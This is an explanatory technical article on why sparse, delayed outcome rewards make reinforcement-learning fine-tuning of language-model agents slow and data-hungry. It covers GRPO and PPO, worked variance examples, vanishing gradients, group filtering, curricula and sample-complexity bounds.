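# Why sparse, delayed rewards make online fine-tuning of language-model agents slow and data-hungry

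## The learning problem and the ways an agent can adapt

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command, querying a database or opening a web page. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Reinforcement learning improves the agent by trial and error. The agent attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make actions from better-scoring attempts more probable. Online fine-tuning repeats this cycle, each time with new attempts by the current version of the model. The agent usually needs a great many attempts to improve much, in large part because the feedback on each attempt is often a single number given at the end.

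In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent real bug reports from xarray, a Python library. The agent had at most 40 turns per attempt, with one block of shell commands per turn, and earned a reward of 1 if its patch resolved the issue and 0 if not. In one recorded attempt, the agent wrote its first patch at turn 27, revised it until turn 34, spent five turns checking code and examples, submitted at turn 40 and passed. The training algorithm receives a single 1 for all of this, which doesn't show whether the patch at turn 27 was already correct or whether the long investigation before it was necessary. In another attempt at the same bug, the agent patched the code at turn 30 but was still running tests when its turns ran out, so it earned 0 regardless of the patch's quality.

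### Basic terms

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the first observation to the final outcome. Many papers call it a rollout or a trajectory. The horizon, written H or T, is the number of decisions in an episode. In the example, it is 40 if each turn counts as one decision. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, also treats each token (the word fragment a model produces at each step) as a decision, and by that count the horizon of a coding episode can exceed 100,000.

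An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, written π(a | s) for the probability of action a in situation s. A language model's policy depends on its weights, θ, and its context, c, which is the text in its input. Experience can change the agent's later behavior by altering either one.

An outcome reward gives one score to a whole episode, while a process reward scores an individual step, such as locating the faulty file. Outcome rewards can give partial credit. In a simulated science laboratory that Mirtaheri and colleagues also used, the agent's reward was the fraction of the task's subgoals it had reached, given only at the end of the episode.

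To judge an action, a training algorithm needs something to compare it with. The value of a situation, V(s), is the reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows its current policy, and Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect after taking action a there. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines the advantage as the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose that from some point in a task, an agent passes the tests 30% of the time overall, and 50% of the time if it opens the right file next. Opening that file then has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

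Nobody knows these expectations exactly, so the algorithm has to estimate them. A critic is a second model that learns to predict future reward. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which an actor learns the policy and the critic learns the value function used to evaluate it. A baseline is a reference level that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. It can be the critic's prediction, but GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the most common method in this literature, instead uses the average score of several attempts at the same task. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, describes GRPO as a critic-free way to cut the cost of training. However, a group average measures how hard the task was for the agent, not how promising its position was at turn 12.

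### Four difficulties

Discussions of sparse, delayed rewards often run together four difficulties that can occur separately.

Success may be rare. A reward is sparse when it is zero or absent for most actions or most episodes. The unadapted model in the xarray example failed all sixteen of its attempts at the bug described above, which left sixteen identical scores and no better attempt to imitate. Over all 22 bugs it succeeded in 13.4% of attempts. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal measure of sparsity. A task is ε-information-sparse if

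max over π of E[ D_KL( P(Z | s, a) ‖ P(Z | s) ) ] ≤ ε

where Z is the total reward from that point and D_KL measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. In words: whatever the policy, knowing which action the agent took changes the forecast of its reward very little on average.

A reward can also be plentiful but late. Pignatelli and colleagues warn that the literature often confuses sparse rewards with delayed ones, and the baseline results of Mirtaheri and colleagues show that a task with a longer possible delay can produce rewards more often. On file-management tasks in AppWorld, a simulated suite of everyday apps, the unadapted model had up to 40 turns and succeeded in 57.7% of attempts. On database repairs it had at most five turns and succeeded in only 28.5%. Delay mainly harms methods that give more credit to later actions. In a classic test problem, an agent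 must pick up a key early to open a door much later, and such a method reinforces the last steps to the door more than picking up the key. GRPO avoids this fault because it gives every token in an episode the same advantage, so the distance between action and reward matters less than the number of actions that share the reward.

The score also varies by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 episodes by running each agent ten times in each configuration on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. One agent solved 34.4% of the issues on a single try. Given five tries, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. The same agent with the same weights would therefore both pass and fail within five attempts on more than a third of the issues. Even when another agent always chose the most probable token (temperature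 0), its score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten runs, because rounding and the batching of requests differ from run to run. Episodes typically diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

Longer tasks probably make this worse. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found the most variation on complex tasks spanning several applications and the least on simple operations. It attributes this to complex tasks having more points at which runs can diverge. The cases it describes had three runs each, so they illustrate the pattern without measuring it precisely. One model scored 0.10 on a task in all three runs, and steady failure like this is a problem of sparsity, not noise. Chance variation can also be useful, because a method that compares attempts at the same task can learn only where their scores differ.

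The remaining difficulty is credit assignment, working out which actions in an episode caused its result. Pignatelli and colleagues trace the problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, who observed that each success in a complex task involves a vast number of internal decisions and asked how to divide the credit among them. Language-model agents face this problem on a large scale. Zhang puts typical episodes at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one coding setup that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. With one score per episode, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of sound actions after it, so the algorithm has to find the turn that mattered and then the tokens that mattered within it.

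An agent that never picks up the key and opens the door has an exploration problem, while one that has done so several times and still does not improve has a credit assignment problem. According to Pignatelli and colleagues, the minimum success rate a method needs to start learning is a fundamental open question. They also report that common algorithms often fail to get a reliable signal from a few isolated successes, and that replaying those successes more often helps a great deal.

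### What each method keeps from an episode

Reinforcement learning is one of several ways an agent can learn from experience. These methods differ in what they change and in how much information they keep from each episode.

| Method | What changes | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the agent's own episodes | Weights | The actions of selected episodes, usually successes, as examples to imitate | Failed episodes; differences in merit between the steps of a success |
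| Reinforcement learning | Weights | The agent's actions, weighted by how the episode scored against a baseline | Written feedback on the result; the episode itself, after a few updates |
| Prompt rewriting | Instructions | A general lesson in words | Most particulars, and anything the rewriting model overlooked |
| Stored memory and in-context learning | Other text in the model's input | Whole episodes, or notes on them | Whatever does not fit or does not come up in retrieval |

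The grader in the xarray experiment also reported how many of the required tests had passed, but GRPO did not use this written feedback. Self-distillation is a variant of fine-tuning that tries to use such information. The model repeats its predictions with a hint in its input, such as the feedback or a successful attempt at the same task, and training moves its predictions without the hint towards those it made with it.

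In-context learning (placing past experience in the input, with the weights unchanged) can preserve an episode almost intact, but the input soon fills up. Mirtaheri and colleagues allowed 75,776 tokens for past episodes and up to 24,576 for each new attempt, so about three full-length attempts would fit. An average episode from the coding setup that Zhang cites would not fit. The agent's designer must then drop old episodes, stop adding new ones or store summaries, which requires judging what mattered in each episode.

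In GEPA, one of the best-known methods for rewriting prompts, a model reflects on past attempts, proposes changes to the instructions, and keeps the versions that score best on a small validation set. The resulting instructions can fit recent experience too closely. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) trained one model on tool use, then financial questions, then biology. GEPA raised performance on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was lost after the biology stage. In the same study, GRPO, which updates the model's weights, handled changed facts best but remained sensitive to noisy rewards. The three-stage test used ordinary supervised tasks, so it is better evidence about forgetting than about long episodes. Weight updates carry a similar risk, since a change that helps one task can harm another.

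### When the learning takes place

Most reinforcement learning happens before deployment. Developers train the model on a large collection of tasks, freeze its weights and release it. Using thousands of episodes may be reasonable at this stage, because every later user benefits and no user waits for the training to finish.

Online updating during deployment is less forgiving because the agent is scored on the same tasks it learns from. Mirtaheri and colleagues simulated this by scoring an agent's first sixteen attempts at each task before letting it learn from them, then carrying its memory or weight changes over to the next task. The weight changes took the form of a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that is trained while the original model stays fixed. This protocol is still generous in allowing sixteen fresh attempts at each task. That is possible in a copy of a code repository,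 but an assistant that has just emailed a customer cannot undo the email and try again.

An agent may also attempt one task repeatedly, such as replaying a single text-adventure game from the Jericho collection or searching for a better solution to one mathematical problem. Only performance on that task counts, and the agent can forget everything afterwards. A method that memorises a winning sequence succeeds here but would fail in the other two settings, so results from one setting may not hold in another.

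### What "slow" and "data-hungry" can mean

Sample efficiency is the improvement an agent achieves for a given number of episodes. Episodes are the most important resource to conserve when each attempt involves a real customer, a laboratory instrument or a scarce set of tasks, but training uses other resources too.

Tokens measure how much text the model processes or produces, and the same number of episodes can require vastly different numbers of tokens. Zhang gives about 500 tokens for a solution to a school-level mathematics problem. The coding episodes of Bjarnason and colleagues used roughly 426,000 tokens each, or 25.58 billion in total.

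Waiting time depends on what can run in parallel. Sixteen simultaneous attempts take as long as the slowest one, and in the xarray experiment an attempt could last two hours. Two successive rounds could take four hours, not counting training, and extra machines would not shorten them. Computation is the total work done by the hardware, including calculating weight changes. Monetary cost depends on all of these, but not in fixed proportion. Prompt rewriting may call an expensive outside model, while fine-tuning requires access to the weights and machines that can train them.

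A method can use less of one resource but more of another. For each task, Mirtaheri and colleagues gave GRPO 32 attempts and eight weight updates, and gave the self-distillation method SDPO 48 attempts and three updates. In-context learning used 32 attempts and no updates, but each later attempt could include up to 75,776 tokens of past experience in its input, which adds computation for as long as the agent keeps them in context.

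## How a policy gradient learns from one episode, and why the result is noisy

A policy gradient method tries to raise the average reward over every episode the agent might produce. Write τ for an episode, R(τ) for its total reward and p_θ(τ) for its probability when the model has weights θ. The objective is

J(θ) = E[ R(τ) ] = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) R(τ)

Its gradient, ∇J(θ), is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises this average fastest. Nobody can compute the full sum, because even a short episode can unfold in far too many ways, so the algorithm estimates the gradient from the few episodes it has. The estimate is correct on average, but an estimate from a single episode is mostly noise.

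### From an average to one episode

The grader is often a test suite or a database check, which nobody can differentiate. The derivation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore works on the probabilities instead. Since ∇p = p ∇ log p, the gradient of the sum is itself an average over episodes:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) ∇ log p_θ(τ) ]

The probability of an episode is a long product: the chance of the starting situation, then at every step the chance of the agent's action and the chance of the environment's response. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the agent's own terms depend on θ. The environment's terms drop out, so the algorithm needs no model of how a website or a code repository behaves:

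∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

Each ∇ log π term is the change to the weights that makes the action at step t more probable. Two refinements give the estimator called REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the return G_t, the reward from step t onward, replaces the total. The algorithm also subtracts a baseline b:

ĝ = Σ_t (G_t − b) ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

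Subtracting the baseline b changes the noise in the gradient estimate but not its average. The action probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so the term that b adds averages to b Σ_a π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = b∇1 = 0. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, failures contribute nothing unless there is a baseline, and every success reinforces all the actions in it. If the baseline is between 0 and 1, failures also change the weights, making the actions the agent took less likely.

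With an outcome reward, every reward before the last step is zero, so G_t is the same number R at every step. If the baseline is also constant within the episode, the estimator becomes

ĝ = (R − b) Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

Every token has the same multiplier, R − b, whether it names the faulty file or closes a bracket. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove this for GRPO and call it a credit assignment failure. The multiplier is the same for every token because of the baseline as well as the outcome reward. A critic that predicts a different value at each position would give each token a different multiplier, even with a single reward at the end.

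The gradient is still correct on average when every action in an episode gets the same multiplier. An irrelevant action occurs in both good and bad episodes, so over enough episodes the updates to its probability cancel out. REINFORCE assigns credit only through this averaging, which is why it needs so many episodes.

### PPO and GRPO

The formula holds only for episodes from the current policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), allows several updates from one batch of episodes. It compares each action's probability now with its probability when the agent took it, ρ_t = π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t), and maximizes

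min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

where A_t is the estimated advantage and "clip" holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and an action with a positive advantage had probability 0.30. Once its probability passes 0.36, that action gives no further push. PPO normally gets its advantages from a critic.

Training a good critic is difficult here. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, notes that the critic is usually about as large as the model itself, and that a reward on the last token alone makes it hard to learn accurate values for all the others. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but not its critic. In a group of G attempts with rewards r_1 to r_G, each token of attempt i has the advantage

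A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation:

A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out exactly what the division does when rewards are 0 or 1. Let σ be the standard deviation of the group's scores. The group's whole contribution points from its failed attempts towards its successful ones, with a multiplier of σ under GRPO and σ² under Dr. GRPO. For a group of eight:

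| Successes | Advantage of a success / failure, GRPO | Advantage of a success / failure, Dr. GRPO | Group's multiplier, GRPO / Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 0.875 / −0.125 | 0.33 / 0.11 |
| 4 | 1 / −1 | 0.5 / −0.5 | 0.50 / 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 / −2.65 | 0.125 / −0.875 | 0.33 / 0.11 |

The division narrows the gap between even and lopsided groups, but an even split still has the largest multiplier. Verma warns that the division makes GRPO give the most weight to tasks where almost every attempt has the same outcome. That is true only of the one attempt that differs from the rest, such as a lone success with an advantage of 2.65, and not of the group as a whole.

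When an agent rarely succeeds, this extra weight helps it learn from its few successes but can also reinforce lucky ones. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a correct answer reached by luck gets the same large weight as one reached by sound reasoning. Dropping the division reduces that risk but also weakens the signal from the hardest tasks the agent can sometimes solve.

Original GRPO also divides each attempt's contribution by the attempt's length, so a long failure receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Dr. GRPO removes this division too. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems, the change substantially shortened wrong answers.

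### Twenty choices, one of which matters

A small example shows how much noise the shared multiplier creates. An agent makes 20 independent choices between A and B, picking each with probability 1/2. Only choice 7 affects the result. The episode succeeds with probability 0.6 if choice 7 is A and 0.4 if it is B. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the baseline is 0.5, the true average reward.

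Each choice has one adjustable number, its logit z, with the probability of A equal to 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). At even odds, ∇ log π is +0.5 if the agent picked A and −0.5 if it picked B. The episode's gradient on choice 7 is that number times R − 0.5, which leaves four cases:

| Choice 7 | Result | Probability | R − b | ∇ log π | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | 0.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
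| A | failure | 0.2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| B | success | 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| B | failure | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 |

The push has size 0.25 and goes towards A with probability 0.6 and towards B with probability 0.4, so the mean push towards A is 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.05. The variance is 0.25² − 0.05² = 0.06, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.245. The gradient correctly favors A on average, but the noise in a single episode is about five times the signal.

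For each of the other 19 choices, the logit is equally likely to be pushed up or down by 0.25, so the push has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25. A single episode doesn't show which choice matters, because all 20 logits receive a push of the same size.

Averaging N episodes divides the standard deviation by √N. For choice 7's mean to stand two standard errors above zero, a common rough test for a real effect, N must satisfy

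0.05 = 2 × 0.245 / √N, so N ≈ 96

By then the algorithm has decent evidence about choice 7 taken alone, but the update still moves the other 19 logits as well. Their errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to 19 × 0.0625 = 1.1875 per episode. The typical combined size of these errors equals the signal on choice 7 when

√(1.1875 / N) = 0.05, so N = 475

With perfect credit assignment, the algorithm would adjust only the logits for choice 7, the only choice that mattered. It would still need 96 episodes, rather than 475, because success depends partly on chance even when choice 7 is right.

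Increasing the number of choices from 20 to 100 raises the second episode count to 2,475 but leaves the first at 96. With 20 choices, if choice 7 mattered half as much, with success probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, both counts would roughly quadruple, the first to about 396 and the second to 1,900. A poor baseline also raises both counts. Setting b = 0 in the original example raises them to 196 and 950.

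The example understates the effect of noise in a real model. Its 19 irrelevant logits can change without hurting the score, but a language model uses the same weights to produce every token, so noise from irrelevant tokens also disturbs the relevant ones. Learning can also be easier for a real agent than in the example, because the agent often has several decisions that matter and related tasks can reinforce the same lesson. The figures of 96 and 475 illustrate scaling and are not forecasts for any actual system.

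### When success is rare

In the 20-choice example the agent succeeds half the time, which is nearly ideal. Suppose instead that a task has 20 steps, the agent must get every step right, and it gets each one right with probability 0.9. It then succeeds in 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of episodes. With 50 steps at the same accuracy per step, it succeeds in about 0.5% of episodes, or roughly one in 194.

The expected gradient shrinks in proportion to the success rate. If each step has its own logit, the expected gradient on that logit is the success rate times the step's chance of failure, which is 0.1. This gives 0.012 for the 20-step task and 0.0005 for the 50-step task.

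GRPO has an added difficulty, because it learns nothing from a group whose scores all agree. If the agent succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts is uniform with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

When p = 0.05 and G = 8, about 66% of groups have uniform scores, almost always because every attempt fails. For the 50-step task, the figure is 96%, and even with groups of 64 it would be 72%. A group of one always has an advantage of zero, because its only score is also the group's average. An agent that gets only one try at each task therefore cannot use standard GRPO.

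Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts each. They calculated that groups of eight attempts would give no gradient on 44% of the problems, and groups of 64 would give none on 17%. When they drew groups of eight from the recorded attempts, 43% contained only successes or only failures, close to the prediction. They also calculated that a group must have 11 attempts to deliver 95% of the gradient an unlimited group would give on a problem the model solves half the time, and 69 attempts on one it solves 5% of the time.

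Agent training wastes episodes in the same way. Zhai and Wang (2026), in *Selective Rollout*, ran a 7-billion-parameter model eight times on each of 100 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. All eight attempts failed on 25 tasks and all eight succeeded on 14, so 39% of the groups gave GRPO no learning signal. Each attempt could last up to 30 steps, and generating attempts took about 95% of the training time.

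Uniform groups also shrink the gradient. Zhai and Wang's training loss averages over every episode in the batch, including those with zero advantage, so if 40% of a batch of 80 episodes are in uniform groups, the gradient is only 60% as large as it would be if the loss averaged over the other 48 alone. A higher learning rate could compensate, but the estimate would still be noisier because it comes from 48 episodes instead of 80.

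### Gradients that vanish even when known exactly

More attempts make a mixed group more likely, so uniform groups might look like a pure sampling problem. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, showed that the trouble goes deeper. They proved that for any input x,

‖∇V(x; θ)‖ ≤ 6 L γ · STD(x)^(2/3)

Here V(x; θ) is the expected reward, L is the output length, γ measures how strongly the model's outputs depend on its weights, and STD(x) is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own outputs. If nearly all of those outputs earn the same reward, the true gradient is close to zero, even when that reward is poor and much better outputs exist. For a pass/fail task with probability p of passing, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p = 0.5 and 0.07 for the 50-step task above.

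The experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, both very small by current standards, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many inputs had a low reward that barely varied across the model's outputs. PPO raised the reward less on these inputs than on others, while supervised training on reference answers raised it more evenly. To test whether poor exploration was the cause, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with few enough outputs to compute the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still made little progress on the low-variation inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward. In a simplified linear model, they proved that the time needed grows at least as 1/STD² for reinforcement learning, where STD is the standard deviation of the reward, but only as the logarithm of 1/STD for supervised training.

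Raising the learning rate did not help because it enlarges the whole batch's update, so inputs with almost no gradient still contribute little compared with the rest. These were single-response tasks without sparse rewards, so the results provide little direct evidence about a 40-turn agent. Earlier theory that Razin and colleagues cite suggests the problem is worse in long episodes, because with sparse rewards the gradient can shrink exponentially with the horizon, as it does in the 50-step example.

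### Restoring the signal

Razin and colleagues found that a short period of supervised training before reinforcement learning worked best. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, they first trained the model on reference answers for 1% of the inputs, using 40% of the usual number of supervised steps. Reinforcement learning then reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full supervised training. A few examples were enough to make the model attempt the right kind of answer, so its attempts could earn different rewards. The method needs someone to supply good examples.

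Another remedy is to discard uniform groups. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that keeps sampling tasks until its batch contains only groups with mixed results. With this filter, the system reached the same performance in fewer training steps, but the discarded episodes still took as much computation to generate as the useful ones. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, with one adjustable number per problem, learning was fastest with filtering but needed 3.5 times as much sampling.

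Results on filtering are mixed. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that filtering held back accuracy after about step 75 and substantially increased the compute needed for each step. DAPO's published rule keeps or drops each group of answers whole, which does not fit the paper's explanation that the filter can remove a problem's correct answers and leave the inferior ones.

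A stronger objection, from *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), is that with a fixed group size the filter mostly discards the hardest tasks, which the agent most needs to learn. The paper proposes sampling more attempts on tasks where successes are rare. Filtering also distorts the baseline. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that GRPO's advantages are biased once uniform groups are excluded, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not fix this. For example, if a task has a 5% success rate, a mixed group of eight attempts must still contain at least one success. The average score in the groups that pass the filter is therefore about 15%, which makes a success look less exceptional than it is.

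Zhai and Wang tried to reduce the time spent running episodes. After ten steps, they compared the actions in a group's eight attempts and stopped the group if the actions were nearly identical, since such groups usually ended with identical scores. Over four training runs, this cut the total time by 10.7%. The success rate on 50 unseen tasks rose by 2.5 percentage points, but that is little more than one task, so it is weak evidence of better learning.

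Another approach is to amplify the rare successes, as *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) does for correct answers to hard mathematics problems. This is riskier when more of the successes are luck. A patch that passes a thorough test suite is probably less often a fluke than a correct short numerical answer, so the method may suit coding agents better than some other uses.

Curricula change the task so that success is no longer rare. If each step succeeds with probability 0.9, an agent that starts five steps from the end finishes 59% of the time, however long the full task is. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts the agent near the end of a recorded successful episode and moves the starting point back as the agent becomes reliable. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method reached 96.1% success on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated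 online store, it reached 82.6%, compared with 66.1% for GRPO.

Some of these gains come from the method giving separate credit to the early and late parts of each episode, rather than from the curriculum. Du and colleagues took the GRPO figures from earlier work instead of rerunning the baseline. Their method requires a successful episode for every training task and an environment that can restart from the middle of an episode.

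### Small steps and fresh episodes

An algorithm can update after every episode, instead of first collecting 96 or 475, and let the errors cancel over time, but only if each update is small. In the 20-choice example, the expected gradient on choice 7 is 0.2q(1 − q), where q is the current probability of A. With a step size of 0.1, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 takes roughly 660 episodes. Over those episodes, each irrelevant logit drifts by about 0.6 in a random direction, enough to turn a 50% choice into roughly 65% or 35%. A step size of 0.01 takes ten times as many episodes, roughly 6,600, but reduces the drift only by a factor of about three, to about 0.2, which still turns a 50% choice into roughly 55% or 45%.

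Language-model training uses very small steps. DeepSeekMath set the learning rate to 0.000001 and sampled 64 answers per question. More than two years later, *Learning from Hard Prompts* used the same rate with 16 answers per question, a batch size of 512 and 200 training steps, or at least 100,000 answers in all.

Old episodes are also hard to reuse. In principle, an algorithm can correct for a change of policy by weighting each episode by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, but this weight is a product of the ratios for all the agent's tokens. If the new policy makes each of 1,000 tokens just 1% more probable, the episode's weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and that one episode can dominate the batch. PPO and GRPO avoid the product by using a separate, clipped ratio for each token, an approximation that works only while the old and new policies remain close.

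*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) notes that earlier policy-gradient methods typically took a single update from each batch, while PPO can safely take several. The number is still low for language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives one to four updates per batch as common practice, and DeepSeekMath made only one before collecting new answers.

DeepSeekMath also directly tested whether fresh data matters, by fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers, generated either by the original model or by the current one as training progressed. The two versions performed about equally at first, when the current model still resembled the original, but fresh answers gave clearly better results later. Large training systems do use slightly old episodes, because waiting for every attempt to finish would leave expensive hardware idle. They still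 need a steady supply of new ones, so an agent that has collected 500 episodes cannot learn everything they contain by training on them repeatedly.

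## What proofs say about the number of episodes needed

The episode counts in the 20-choice example come from one simple algorithm, which gives every action in an episode the same multiplier. A better algorithm might learn more from the same scores, and proofs can limit how much more. An upper bound is a number of episodes that is enough for a particular algorithm to get within ε of the best possible average reward. A lower bound is a number of episodes that every algorithm needs on at least one problem in a given class. Both usually omit constants and logarithms, so they describe how the number of episodes needed grows with the horizon H but don't predict a count for a real agent.

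### Recovering step rewards from their total

Suppose that every action earns its own reward, but the agent sees only the sum. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied this case for an agent with S possible situations and A possible actions. After each episode, the agent learns its total reward and which actions it took in which situations. If action a in situation s earns r(s, a) on average, and the agent took it d(s, a) times, then

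total reward = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) + noise

Every episode adds one linear equation in S × A unknowns, the individual rewards. Least squares then estimates these rewards by choosing the values whose predicted totals have the smallest squared errors.

For example, suppose an agent has three tools and uses two of them in each episode. Tools 1 and 2 together score 0.7, tools 1 and 3 score 1.1, and tools 2 and 3 score 1.4, so the tools must be worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Three episodes are enough if there is no noise and each tool is worth the same whatever came before it. An agent that always used tools 1 and 2 together would never find out which of them was better, however many episodes it ran.

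Efroni and colleagues measured regret, the reward an agent loses over K episodes compared with the best policy. When the agent sees only each episode's total reward but already knows how its actions change the situation, their best algorithm has regret of order SAH√K. The average loss per episode then falls to ε after about S²A²H²/ε² episodes. With step rewards, the best achievable regret is of order H√(SAK), which gives about SAH²/ε² episodes. The episode bound for total rewards is SA times as large, or 100 times for an agent with 100 combinations of situation and action, and both bounds grow with H².

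That algorithm has to solve a generally intractable optimization problem. A practical version, which also learns how actions change the situation, has regret of order S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K. Efroni and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could close these gaps.

A language-model agent's situation is the text in its context, so S is far too large for a table of rewards. Later proofs replace the table with a set of candidate reward functions and assume that the true one is among them.

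### The price of a single label

Learning from a fixed dataset separates the cost of poor feedback from the cost of exploration. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, consider a learner that receives recorded episodes, each with one noisy label whose average equals the episode's total reward. Each step can earn up to 1, so the total can reach H. The learner also needs data that cover the right actions, which the following ratio measures:

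C_sa = max over steps, s and a of (how often the best policy takes a in s) / (how often the data do)

If C_sa is 2, the best policy takes no action in any situation more than twice as often as the data do.

Ren and Xie's algorithm, OPAC, fits a model of the step rewards to the labels by least squares and learns a value function consistent with it. Among the estimates that fit the data about equally well, it favors a pessimistic one, to avoid actions that look good only because the data contain few examples of them. OPAC needs at most about H⁴C_sa/ε² episodes. Ren and Xie also prove that any algorithm can need H⁴/ε² episodes, even when C_sa is at most 2. They cite an earlier lower bound of H³/ε² for learners that receive a reward at every step, and so attribute the extra factor of H to having only a single label per episode.

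Part of this growth arises because the largest possible total reward also grows with H. If ε is a fixed fraction of that maximum, the bound grows as H² with a single label and as H with step rewards. Doubling the horizon then quadruples the number of episodes needed with a single label and doubles it with step rewards.

The H⁴ bound comes from a simple problem. Each episode has H steps with two actions each, and the agent's choice doesn't affect which step comes next. At each step, one action earns (1 + Δ)/2 on average and the other earns (1 − Δ)/2. The agent in the recorded data chose its actions at random. Each episode's label is H with probability (total reward)/H and 0 otherwise, so it is effectively a pass or a fail.

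Choosing the better action at one step raises the chance of a pass by only Δ/H. Detecting this difference takes about H²/Δ² episodes, because the count grows with the inverse square of the effect, as it did in the 20-choice example when halving the effect of choice 7 quadrupled the count. The problem is hardest when Δ is around ε/H, just large enough that a learner unable to tell the actions apart would miss its target. Substituting this value gives about H⁴/ε² episodes.

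The same arithmetic shows where the factors of H come from. If the learner saw a reward of 0 or 1 at every step, it would need about 1/Δ² episodes, or H²/ε², because each episode tests all the steps at once. If it saw only the sum of those rewards, noise from the other steps would raise the number of episodes to about H³/ε². Without noise, it could work out every step's reward from the sums of roughly H suitably varied episodes, as in the tool example. Replacing the sum with a pass-or-fail label adds the last factor of H. On this problem, step rewards therefore remove two factors of H compared with a pass-or-fail label, one of which is due to the label's coarseness. The H³/ε² bound for step rewards comes from a different set of problems.

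These results can't be used to forecast how many episodes training will need. With the constant from the proof, the lower bound is H⁴/(1024²ε²), which is less than one episode for a horizon H of 40 and an error ε of 10% of the maximum total reward.

### When every step must succeed

Some tasks give no credit for partial success, whereas a sum of rewards does. Ren and Xie also analyze an objective that equals 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Again there are H steps with two actions each, only one of which is correct, and the recorded agent chose at random. With this objective, any learner can need on the order of 2^H episodes. If it has 2^(H−2) or fewer, its average success rate will be at least 1/8 below the best possible for some correct sequence. That threshold is 262,144 episodes for 20 steps and about 275 billion for 40.

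The reason is that a failure doesn't reveal which steps were wrong, or how many. Any two candidates for the correct sequence would produce the same data unless some episode matches one of them, so until then the learner can only guess between them. The probability that any of n random episodes matches either candidate is at most n × 2^(1−H). With a reward at each step, a single episode would reveal the whole sequence, because wherever the recorded action was wrong, the other one is right.

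Collecting fresh episodes doesn't remove the difficulty, since each failure still rules out only one of the 2^H possible action sequences. A single success reveals every correct action, which leaves no credit to assign. The number of episodes needed here grows exponentially with H only because success is so rare.

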